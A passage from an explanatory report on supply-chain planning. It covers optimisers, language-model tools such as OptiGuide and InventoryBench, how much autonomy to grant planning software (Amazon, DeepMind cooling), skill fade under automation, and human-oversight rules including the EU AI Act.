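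But the district's savings didn't show the full effect on the city either. Suppose an earlier start at one school saves $200,000 a year in bus costs, while 200 families each pay an extra $1,500 for after-school care. An optimiser that counts only bus costs will recommend the change, even though the families lose $300,000 and the city as a whole is $100,000 worse off.

An analyst could add the cost of childcare or limit how far any school's hours may move, much as UPS limited changes to its customers' positions. Neither change would determine how much extra sleep for teenagers justifies a harder morning for younger children. The School Committee had the authority to make that choice, but the plan also depended on thousands of parents rearranging their work.

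Boston dropped the new hours but kept working with the MIT team on its buses. After two years with the routing software, the district was running nearly 400 fewer trips, according to The 74. *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, a later work by Bertsimas and Delarue, describes a district that used a simplified version of their software in 2021 to compare the costs of several scenarios before choosing which schools to use that summer. Comparing scenarios makes the trade-offs easier to discuss, but families still need to see them before officials choose.

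### Time, reversibility and who bears the loss

| | California's grid | UPS | Boston's schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Minutes in the real-time market | Before the van leaves, then on the road | Months before the new hours began |
| Can people undo a mistake? | They can change the next plan but can't undo a blackout | They can change the route the next day | Easily before families rearrange their work, with difficulty afterwards |
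| Who bears most of the loss? | Electricity customers | UPS, with some cost to drivers and customers | Families |

A company that plans supply each week has more time than a grid operator and can usually wait for a colleague to approve a change. Its staff may still pad forecasts, as the retailer's staff did when they entered the stock they wanted. If the planner at the South plant adds 50 units to its target most weeks so that it schedules enough staff for a surge, an analyst should instead add a requirement for 50 units of spare capacity there, so that the company pays for the extra staff without ordering components it doesn't need.

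A supply company should also count changes to forecasts separately from changes to finished plans, as CAISO's monitor does. Exceptional dispatches provided only 0.41% of California's electricity, but that figure excludes the 1,400 megawatts that operators added to the evening forecast. Anyone who looked only at the dispatches would conclude that the operators rarely intervened.

The most useful lesson from UPS is to try a plan out with the people who will carry it out, then add a penalty to the model for changing their routine. In the earlier example, a two-cent change in South's estimated unit cost caused the optimiser to move 200 units between plants to save $2. A penalty of $0.50 per unit moved would add $100 to the cost of that switch, so the optimiser would keep the existing plan. It would still move production when the saving was larger than the penalty. Past practice can include bad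 habits, so the company should review the penalty as UPS's planners reviewed their base routes.

UPS also had an easier problem than Boston because it paid for most of its own mistakes. A route that wasted fuel or a driver's time raised UPS's costs, so the company had a strong reason to fix it. Boston's school district could save money on buses while parents paid for childcare, and the district's accounts would have shown only the saving.

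A private company can choose its objective without a public vote, subject to its contracts and any legal duties of oversight, but its customers can leave. When Y ran short in the bigger promotion, the model contained no basis for favouring the supermarket over the small shops. The sales staff who deal with both should see the possible ways to split Y before anyone approves the plan, while there is still time for South to add a shift or for the company to warn its customers.

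## Adding language models to the planning process

Sales staff who want to compare several ways of splitting Y usually need an analyst to change the planning model and run it again. A large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to write prose and computer code, may let them ask for the comparison in ordinary English. It can explain a plan that the optimiser has already computed, in which case a bad explanation misleads the reader but doesn't change the plan. It can also turn a request into a change to the planning model, but if it mistranslates the request, the optimiser produces a correct plan for the wrong problem. Finally, it can set the quantities itself, without an optimiser, and may then order the wrong amount.

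### From a question to an answer at Microsoft

When planners at Microsoft's Azure business couldn't see why the optimiser had chosen a particular supplier or date for a server shipment, they had to ask the engineers. Li and colleagues report that a single what-if question used to take up more than three operators and an on-call engineer. Their system, OptiGuide, puts a language model (GPT-4 in the version they described in 2023) between the planner and the optimiser.

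The example used to explain OptiGuide is a small coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three cafés. Suppose a planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. OptiGuide first adds to the question examples of other questions with the code that answers them, and notes on functions that the company's engineers have written. The language model then writes the code, which here is one line setting the quantity shipped on that route to zero. A checking step called the safeguard tests the code and, if it fails, sends it back to the language model for a new version. The optimiser solves the changed planning model, and the language model turns the output into a short answer in English.

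With the data that Li and colleagues published, the cheapest plan costs $2,470, and closing the route raises the cost to $2,760. The optimiser does all of this arithmetic, so the language model only has to copy the figures correctly.

"Why" questions work the same way. If North's planner asks why the one-product plan gives North 880 units instead of 800, the software can cap North at 800, solve again and report that the cost would rise from $17,440 to $17,600.

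Li and colleagues present the design as good for privacy because the company's data stay in its own database and optimiser. But the results pass through the language model, which uses them to write the answer.

Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* that the system saves Azure's planners about 23% of the time they spend investigating shipments. A related tool takes minutes, instead of about a week, to compare each new demand plan with the previous one and draft an email explaining the changes. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the paper describes no comparison group, so these figures are best read as the company's own estimates.

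### Where a wrong translation goes unnoticed

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five planning problems. They grouped similar test questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a set as passed only if every answer was right. When the prompt included ten examples from the same set, GPT-4 passed 93% of the sets. With ten examples from other sets it passed at most 84%, and with no examples 59%. Simchi-Levi and colleagues put the deployed system's accuracy at around 90%, and Microsoft has so far limited it to the most common what-if questions. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be just as hard to notice.

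The safeguard can catch code that crashes but may miss code that runs and answers a different question. Suppose the planner asks about losing the route from supplier 1 to roastery 2, but the language model closes the route to roastery 1 instead. The cheapest plan doesn't use that route, so the cost stays at $2,470, and the planner reads that losing the route to roastery 2 would cost nothing. Li and colleagues saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because of mistakes in matching names.

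Sometimes the request is ambiguous. One of their examples is a question about delivering an order "fifteen days earlier", which could mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline. At the two-plant company, a planner might ask what happens if North loses 10% of its capacity. If the language model takes 10% off the nominal capacity of 1,000 units, North can make 900 and the plan costs $17,400. If it takes 10% off the demonstrated capacity of 880, North can make 792, the plants fall 8 units short and the plan costs $17,760.

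The existing plan costs $17,440, and losing capacity can't make the best plan cheaper, so the answer of $17,400 must be wrong. But a planner who had forgotten the existing plan's cost would have no reason to doubt the answer.

The software can make these mistakes easier to catch by displaying the change, such as "North's capacity: 880 to 792", before solving. The planner can also ask a question with a known answer. For example, closing South for a week should raise the cost to $30,400 and leave 720 units short. If the software reports no change, it has probably failed to find South in the data.

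### Ready-made functions and whole new models

Another way to reduce errors is to have the language model write less code. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions about an existing planning model into five kinds and answers many of them with functions that programmers wrote in advance. A user can look up a figure, ask how to repair an infeasible plan, test a small change, test a large one, or ask why the plan leaves out some option.

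Suppose head office insists on 1,900 units and the planning model allows no shortage. OptiChat looks for the smallest set of constraints that can't all be met at once. These are North's limit of 880, South's limit of 800 and the target itself, and dropping any one of them would remove the conflict. OptiChat then calculates that the plan needs a total adjustment of at least 220 units to become feasible. The company could close that gap with overtime at either plant or by lowering the target. Unless somebody specifies which limits the company can move and what each change costs, the calculation can't show which option is better.

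Putting a question in the wrong category can also produce a wrong answer. OptiChat uses shadow prices for small changes and reruns the optimiser for large ones. If it treated the 1,000-unit expansion of North discussed at the start as a small change, it would report a saving of $2,000 a week instead of $1,200.

Other systems write the whole planning model. OptiMUS, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work, turns a written description of a problem into a linear or mixed-integer programme. It then writes and debugs the code, evaluates the solution and revises its work. None of these steps will reveal a constraint that the description left out, such as the limit on the components that North and South share.

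In 2025 Simchi-Levi and colleagues judged that language models could represent simple supply chains but could not reliably represent complex industrial ones. They also thought that the field lacked tools for validating a complete planning model written by a language model. Language models have improved quickly since then, so the first judgement may already be out of date. The lack of validation tools matters more as language models improve, because people will use them to write planning models too large for anyone to check line by line.

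### Moving stock between five warehouses

*Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system that explains plans and changes their settings for a retailer with stores across the United States. The retailer's goods take 14 to 20 weeks to arrive from abroad. If a distribution centre is about to run out, a new order would come too late, so planners move stock from other centres.

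One part of the system uses a language model to extract the products, weeks and type of decision from a planner's request, and another part changes the settings. An optimiser then chooses the transfers, subject to a minimum shipment size and a ban on changes in the nearest weeks. Finally, a language model writes up the result, item by item for an analyst or by region for an executive.

Venkatachalam tested the system in a simulation with five centres, imposing shortages on one of them. The optimiser moved 294 units to it from the other four, 255 of them in a single week, and the summary reported a saving of $394,734, or about $1,343 per unit moved. Nearly all of the saving must come from avoiding the penalty that the simulation charges for a shortage, so an unrealistic penalty would make the saving unrealistic too.

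The language model's summary may also be wrong that the first centre ended with a healthy supply. Without the transfers, that centre's projected stock fell to minus 1,141 units, and adding 294 would still leave it 847 short if the two figures count the same stock. The model was also instructed to report savings only where the transfers reduced costs, so the summary could omit a week in which a transfer raised them. A planner who reads only the prose would miss both problems, so the summary should always come with the quantities it is based on.

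### When a language model sets the quantities

Several research groups have let language models make operational decisions directly, among them Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025). *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the alternatives. Its benchmark, InventoryBench, contains 1,320 cases, each covering one product for about 50 periods. In 720 cases demand follows an artificial pattern, such as a steady average or a sudden jump. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 products from the fashion retailer H&M. Each unit sold earns a profit, each unit left over costs money to store, and customers who find the product out of stock don't come back for it.

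The classical method in the comparison orders enough to bring stock up to a target. Suppose sales average 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 25, and orders take four weeks to arrive. The method plans for five weeks of demand, or 500 units. If a sale earns four times what it costs to store a unit for a week, the method adds a reserve of 47, so the target is 547 units in stock or on order. It also limits any single order to about 141 units, so that one busy week can't trigger a huge order. The method assumes that demand is steady and that every order arrives on time.

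Baek and colleagues combined this method with a language model in two ways. In one, the language model received the recommended order and could change it. In the other, it estimated demand and delivery times, and the classical formula calculated the order from those estimates. They scored each case by dividing the profit by what a company would have earned from selling every unit demanded without storing any. A loss counted as zero. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

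| Method | All 1,320 cases | Artificial demand, reliable delivery | H&M demand, reliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Language model advised by the classical method | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 |
| Classical method using the language model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 |

When deliveries were reliable, the best arrangement used the language model only for estimates, the equivalent of an input adjustment, and left the arithmetic to the formula. The estimates helped most when demand was rising or falling steadily or had jumped to a new level. On H&M's products, the model could also use the calendar, for example by predicting that swimwear would sell in spring and not in November.

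The overall winner's lead came from the remaining third of the cases, in which each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods, or never. There the classical method scored 0.154, the language model alone 0.353, and the language model with classical advice 0.385. The classical formula failed because it kept counting lost orders as stock in transit. In one case it counted 936 units in transit and recommended ordering nothing. The language model identified several orders as lost, cut the figure to 390 and ordered 210 more units.

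This doesn't show that changing the output is generally better. When the language model supplied estimates to the formula, it had no direct way to write off the missing units. A company that deleted lost orders from its records would give the formula the right figure. Few companies lose a quarter of their orders, so the overall ranking might well differ in practice.

The language model did worst when demand was steady and there was no real change to detect. It scored 0.653 alone, against 0.802 for the classical method. In one case, sales averaged about 100 units a period and reached 145 by chance. The language model treated this as a new level of demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but sales over the next five periods were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The forecasters Fildes and Goodwin studied made the same mistake when they found a reason for every movement.

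The language model also responded little to costs. As the profit on a unit rose from 1 to 19 times the storage cost, the share of periods ending with leftover stock rose only from 73.6% to 76.4% with the language model, compared with 47.0% to 59.7% with the classical method. A buyer this insensitive to costs might keep much the same reserve of Y whether a missing unit cost the company $30 or $300.

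Long delivery times caused the language model more trouble. In cases with steady demand, a four-period delivery time and a profit per unit equal to the storage cost, the language model alone scored 0.015 and the classical method 0.519. Baek and colleagues observe that language models can lose track of what is already on order, which was also the human players' main mistake in the Beer Distribution Game. InventoryBench has only one buyer in each case, so it can't show whether several language models would amplify one another's orders along a supply chain.

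The benefit of combining methods also depended on the language model. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast gave much the same pattern as Gemini. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, all three arrangements scored about 0.46, barely above the classical method, apparently because the model tended to ignore the classical method's recommendation.

### People deciding with the language model's advice

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each could play up to three games, based on H&M swimwear, a blazer and a pair of trousers, with a different form of help in each. With the first form, participants saw the classical recommendation and chose the order. With the second, they also saw the language model's recommendation and its reasoning. With the third, the language model placed the orders, and participants could send it written guidance every four periods. The researchers also ran the same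 games without people for comparison.

| Who chose the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Classical method alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the classical recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model with the classical recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person with both recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model with a person's periodic guidance | 0.464 |

People with both recommendations did better than the language model alone, people with only the classical recommendation, and people who could only give guidance. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and all three differences were statistically significant.

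The changes participants made to the language model's recommendations suggest how they helped. They often departed from its advice just after a jump in demand. For the blazer, they ordered less than it advised in summer and more as autumn approached. They corrected it most persistently on the trousers, where a quarter of orders never arrived. The language model sometimes failed to account for these losses and followed the formula, while participants kept ordering more than it recommended.

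Periodic guidance scored slightly lower than no guidance, 0.464 against 0.482, though the researchers did not test the difference. Guidance may not have helped because participants wrote messages like "make way more generous orders", which left the language model to decide how many units "generous" meant. Someone who can type 210 into a box doesn't have this problem. Baek and colleagues accept that stronger language models or a better way of giving guidance could close or reverse the gap.

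### How many people gained from working with it

A higher average doesn't prove that any player beat both their own unaided result and the language model's. Weak players might have copied the model's advice while strong players ignored it, which would raise the average above that of the players alone or the model alone without anyone combining the two sources of judgement.

Ruling this out requires knowing how each person would have scored in the same game with and without the language model. Nobody can play the same game twice as if for the first time, so Baek and colleagues compared different people. For each person who played without the language model, they took the better of that person's score and the model's own. They then compared the distribution of these figures with that of the scores of people who had the model's advice.

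Suppose 80% of the first group are at or below 0.50, but only 30% of the people with advice are. Then 70% of people score above 0.50 with advice, and at most 20% could have done so by relying on themselves or the language model alone. At least 50% must therefore have gained from the combination. In general,

share who gained ≥ the largest value, over all scores t, of F(t) − G(t)

where F(t) is the share of the first group at or below t, and G(t) is the same share among people with advice. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

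| Game | Least share who gained | 95% confidence interval | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% | 0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% | −0.012 |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% | 0.022 |

Only the average gain for swimwear is clearly different from zero. The shares for the other two games are also uncertain. Each group had only about 20 people, and two groups of that size drawn from the same population will often differ by 10 or 20 percentage points somewhere along the scale. Because the method uses the largest gap in one direction, it tends to give a positive share even when nobody has gained. The formula is sound for a whole population, but with such small samples 30% is an unreliable minimum. The formula also counts any gain, however small.

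The experiment goes against much of the earlier evidence. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which found that teams of people and AI often fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. This can happen when the person rejects good advice or accepts bad advice, as the reviewers of exception lists sometimes did.

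The result may be better here because people and the language model were evenly matched. Averaged over the three games, people with only the classical recommendation scored 0.466 and the language model scored 0.482, and they made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. The blazer game supports this explanation. The language model did well there, 70% of the people without its advice scored no higher than it did, and working together produced no average gain. If this explanation is right, people may contribute less as language models improve.

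Baek and colleagues used small, fast language models, and all three makers have since released stronger ones. Researchers can submit newer systems to the benchmark's public leaderboard, but a higher score for software alone would not show what people add to it. Measuring that would require repeating the classroom experiment with the newer systems.

The participants were also playing a voluntary game in a classroom. They managed one product at a time, with no shared machines or components and no supplier they could call. They could see how many customers had wanted the product after it sold out, which a shop rarely knows. Experienced planners might do better because they know their products, or worse because they have to manage hundreds of them.

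### Whether the planner still supplies the context

Baek and colleagues describe people and language models as "co-pilots" that contribute the same kind of reasoning. Participants improved on the language model in much the same way as it had improved on the formula, by responding to changes in demand, allowing for seasons (blazers sell in autumn, for example) and identifying lost orders. None of this required private knowledge, because the dates, product descriptions and delivery records were all on the screen. A better language model could therefore take over much of what the participants contributed.

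A company has more reason to employ a planner who knows things that aren't on the screen. When the supermarket phones South's planner to say it will drop Y from half its stores, software can't use this information until somebody records it. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe a similar case in which a winter storm closes a factory for seven days. The planner tells the system about the closure in plain English, and the system returns a new plan with its cost and the sales it would lose. The planner still supplies the fact but no longer has to wait for an analyst to enter it.

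A language model may be able to find facts that somebody has written down without a planner's help. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe how one could detect from shipment records that a supplier's deliveries are taking longer, and warn the planner before stock runs low. They also report that a carmaker used one to search thousands of supplier contracts for discounts its buyers had failed to claim, and saved millions of dollars.

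A language model that reads the company's email also makes it easier to count the same news twice. It may cut the forecast for Y after the supermarket writes to the sales team, and South's planner may cut it again after the phone call. The model's changes therefore need a recorded reason and an expiry date, as a planner's do.

Some of the planner's work would still need a person even if a language model supplied more facts. When Y runs short in the bigger promotion, a language model could read the contracts with the supermarket and the small shops, work out the penalties for late delivery and draft several ways to share the shortage. If the contracts don't settle how to share it, someone at the company still has to choose which customers go short and explain the decision to them.

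## How much autonomy to grant, and when to change it

A person should choose which customers go short of a product, but nobody needs to approve every order for the boxes it ships in. Most planning decisions fall between these two, and a company has to decide how far its software may act alone on each. People often describe this choice as a scale. Sheridan and Verplank's well-known version has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. A single scale is hard to apply to a planning system because the system can be automatic in some respects and manual in others.

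### Several settings instead of one scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. When the supermarket pulled half its stores out of the promotion, South's planner gathered the news by phone and worked out what it meant for demand. The optimiser then chose the quantities, and the ERP system sent out the orders once the planner had agreed. A proposal to "automate more" could refer to any of these stages, and the risks differ greatly from one stage to another.

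A system's smartness is also a poor guide to how much it does alone. Boute and Van Mieghem (2019), in *Digital Operations*, separately assess a company's digitisation, automation and the smartness of its systems, along with how far each extends across the company. A rule that orders 1,600 boxes every Monday is fully automated but not at all smart. The optimiser that splits production between North and South is much smarter, but its plan has no effect until a planner approves it.

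*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) sets out an older distinction between control, which includes the power to start, restrict or stop an action, and oversight, which means monitoring what others do, with or without stepping in afterwards. Someone who can cancel an order before the supplier ships it has control. Someone who only reviews last week's orders every Monday has oversight, which may improve next week's orders but can't stop those already shipped.

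### Six settings for three decisions

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) breaks autonomy into six dimensions. The table applies them to three decisions at the two-plant company: reordering boxes, moving Y from the East to the West depot, and closing South.

| Setting | Reordering boxes | Moving Y between depots | Closing South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action scope (what the system may touch) | One item from one supplier | One product at two depots | Nothing; it may only compare costs |
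| Commitment authority (what it may commit the company to) | Orders of 1,200 to 2,000 boxes | Transfers of up to 50 units | None |
| Speed | Minutes | Hours, before the lorry leaves | Months |
| Override structure (who can stop it, and how) | A planner can cancel until the supplier ships | Either depot manager can hold the lorry | Directors decide |
| Links over time | Next week's order can correct a mistake | Nobody can sell the units for two days | Staff and customers may not come back |
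| Tightness of limits | A range for each order and a cap on the total | East must keep a week's stock | No access to any system that could carry it out |

A mistake of 50 units is much more serious in some decisions than in others. If the software orders 50 boxes too many, it can order 50 fewer next week. If it moves 50 units of Y to West and the customers turn up at East, the company could lose $1,500 in shortages. Closing the South plant for one week would raise the cost of the one-product plan by $12,960, and reopening it could take months if its staff had found other jobs.

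The settings also affect each other. A planner's right to cancel an order within an hour is useless if the supplier confirms and ships it within ten minutes, so a company that speeds up a decision may remove an override without meaning to. Dai and colleagues call the general pattern the "autonomy paradox", meaning that the more a system may do by itself, the more explicit its rules have to be. A rule such as "never run down East before a holiday" can stay unwritten when a planner approves every order.

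### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon changed several of these settings over a few years. Its vendor managers used to forecast sales, negotiate with brands and decide how much of each product to put in each warehouse. Senior managers began to ask in 2012 whether people needed to do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz.

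Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, led the team that tried to replace it. Standard forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of the human buyers. Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to vendor managers as advice in their software.

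In 2015 Amazon named the programme Hands off the Wheel and began letting the system act on its own forecasts. Senior managers soon set targets for the share of retail staff's actions that the software should handle alone. Overriding it was easy at first. For example, a manager who heard that a brand was planning a marketing campaign could raise the order, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and some changes needed approval from the head of a product category. The pressure to automate also made people reluctant to try.

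Most of this history comes from former employees. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the automated system was "a better model", although she left soon after automatic ordering began. A former employee whom Kantrowitz calls Tim described product categories that had gone from 12 people to three in two years. Nearly everyone he knew in retail had moved to jobs developing products or programmes. In its short account, Amazon emphasises these moves, saying the purpose was to reassign people to build new products rather than to eliminate jobs. Amazon says the strategy "appears to have paid off", but gives no measurements.

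The vendor managers who stayed moved to auditing the software's inputs. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that the system once failed to forecast plain fashion items such as white socks. A review found that Amazon's data contained 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. Forecasts recovered after staff standardised them (TheWrap published this part of the book too). Herbrich also said that a vendor manager who once handled a few hundred products now handled 10,000 to 100,000, but Amazon said he had meant these numbers only as an example.

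None of these accounts reports how often people overrode the software, how many of their changes helped, or whether shortages and surplus stock fell. The target for automated actions is no substitute, because the figure rises just as much when managers stop making useful changes as when they stop making harmful ones. Forecasts lack information such as news of a marketing campaign. If having to justify an override discouraged people from passing it on, Amazon may have lost money on those products even if the programme saved money overall.

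### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 software from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, recommended settings for the cooling equipment in the company's data centres, and operators decided whether to use them. Operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 the software was changing the settings directly.

DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes software that controls a data centre's cooling. Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the best one that meets a set of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the instruction before carrying it out. Operators can leave automatic mode at any time, and the ordinary control rules then take over. DeepMind reported energy savings of 12% at the start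 and around 30% after nine months.

Later trials in other buildings saved less. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites run with Trane, which makes building-management systems. These results suggest that a company shouldn't assume the best published figure will carry over to its own equipment, though they don't show that the savings at Google's data centres shrank. All of these figures come from the organisations that built the software.

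Cooling suits direct control better than most planning decisions. Energy use and temperature respond quickly, the safe limits are known in advance, and a simpler controller is ready to take over. When software orders winter coats in August, nobody knows until winter whether the order was right. Google also kept it easy to return to the old system, whereas Amazon made its software harder to override over time.

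### The case for letting software act alone

A system that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and no operator could think properly about each one. Delay can also cause problems when there are fewer decisions. If box orders must reach the supplier by noon and the person who approves them is in a meeting until two, approval adds a day to every delivery. The hotel managers lost more by updating room prices late than their private information was worth.

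Software also applies rules consistently, and giving it autonomy prevents harmful overrides. In the first car-parts experiment, merchants' refusals to drop products lost money overall but paid off for new products. This result supports letting software decide on established products and people decide on new ones.

Software may avoid the order swings that people cause. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory study by Long and others in which several language models ran the Beer Distribution Game at a lower total cost than human teams. They attribute much of the gain to the rules around the models, such as decisions about what information to share and spending caps that blocked panic orders. Sterman's players had no such help, so the result doesn't show how people would have done with the same caps. The study was also a simulation, and Dai and colleagues warn that people and language models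 may behave differently under unfamiliar conditions.

### Rare losses and unclear aims

Good results in most weeks can hide rare but costly mistakes. Suppose new ordering software saves $200 in a typical week but makes a $50,000 mistake once every 200 weeks. Over 200 weeks, it saves $39,800 and loses $50,000, for a net loss of $10,200. A 13-week trial would miss the mistake about 94% of the time, and the company would conclude that the software saves money every week.

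Dai and colleagues cite a rare failure in a heavily engineered system. In December 2025 an American regulator disclosed that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had recalled software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. People also make rare and expensive mistakes, but a planner who types an extra zero usually does so on one order, while a software fault can repeat the mistake on every order before anyone notices.

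Autonomy is also risky when a company hasn't decided what it wants. Planners who approve each plan can notice that the model has cut off the company's oldest customer and tell the sales director. If the plan goes straight to the warehouse, the customer may find out before anyone at the company notices. A defender of automation could reply that people often hide unclear aims behind the word "judgement", and that writing an objective down forces a company to discuss it. That is a good reason to write the objective down, but the company should have the discussion before the software acts on that objective.

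### Skills that fade without use

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the usual answer to rare events, letting software handle ordinary weeks and having people take over in a crisis, can fail. People gradually lose the skill for a job they no longer do, but they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than normal.

Bainbridge describes two kinds of knowledge that fade. The first is long-term understanding of how a process behaves, which people acquire by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She warned that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have. The second is a sense of what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this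 picture, whereas someone called to an emergency has to act without it.

Watching a system doesn't preserve these skills, and people are bad at watching. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If South's machines slowly wear out, for instance, an optimiser that keeps moving work to North will hide the decline until North is full.

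Her examples come from industrial processes and aircraft, where an operator may have seconds or minutes to respond. A supply planner usually has hours, and nobody would want to calculate 10,000 lines by hand to stay in practice. A company can do without that skill, but it is harder to replace a planner who knows that North makes 880 units rather than 1,000, which customers will accept a late delivery, and whom to ring at the supplier. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the feel for what a contract leaves out. This is an illustration rather than a measured effect, but the lawyer's work is closer to planning than a pilot's is.

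Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Practice should teach general strategies, because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She also points out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

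### Who answers for an approved mistake

Requiring a person to approve each decision may protect the company from blame without preventing mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required human discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People often follow wrong advice and reject good advice, explanations can increase their trust in a wrong recommendation, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

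He also argues that such policies shift responsibility down to the people who use the system. After a faulty facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy a tool with that record.

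The same thing can happen in an office. If software sends a planner 400 orders to approve in an eight-hour day, the planner has 72 seconds for each. If one of them goes badly wrong, the record will show the planner's name beside it. *Human-on-the-Hook*, by the management consultancy Horváth, describes planning departments where people accept recommendations almost automatically but remain accountable for the results.

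Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and experiments on prediction, and his conclusion is too strong for supply planning in general. Merchants who adjusted car-parts forecasts raised profits, and the supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days compensated for a constraint missing from the software. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. He says how much oversight can improve is an open empirical question, and thinks one promising approach is for people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice.

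He would make an agency's leaders justify the use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public approval. He sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software can do most of the work when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. People should decide alone when discretion matters and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should lead and use an algorithm only where research shows that it helps.

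By this test, a company can automate box orders, but people should decide how to divide a shortage between the supermarket and the small shops. The company can also adopt the written justification without the public vote. The executive who lets the software place orders should sign a document stating the software's limits, the evidence for them and the number of orders each planner can realistically check. If an order within those limits goes wrong, the company should question the limits before it questions the planner on duty.

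### When European law requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This requirement covers planning software only if the software counts as an AI system and has a high-risk use.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) quotes the full text. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) explains that these non-binding guidelines exclude systems used to improve mathematical optimisation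 from the definition.

An ordinary linear programme is therefore probably not an AI system under the Act, though the boundary is unclear. ICCL, an Irish civil-liberties group, points out in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that, under the same guidelines, an AI system's objective may be to optimise a cost function. If a company adds a neural-network forecast or a language model to its optimiser, that part will probably count as AI, even if the optimiser doesn't.

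Most supply planning would still fail the second condition. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The list could cover AI that helps keep a power grid within safe limits, or software that assigns delivery routes according to each driver's record, but it would not cover software that orders boxes. Where the duty applies, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system.

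A change to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both new dates.

The EU's data-protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person. This rule might cover a system that automatically cuts a worker's shifts. Green notes that, read literally, the rule does not apply if a person has even a nominal part in the decision, so a company could comply by adding an approval button that nobody has time to use.

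### Widening authority in stages

A company can find out how much autonomy works by granting it gradually, starting with a decision whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse. Suppose the two plants use 1,600 boxes a week, and the company wants software to order the boxes.

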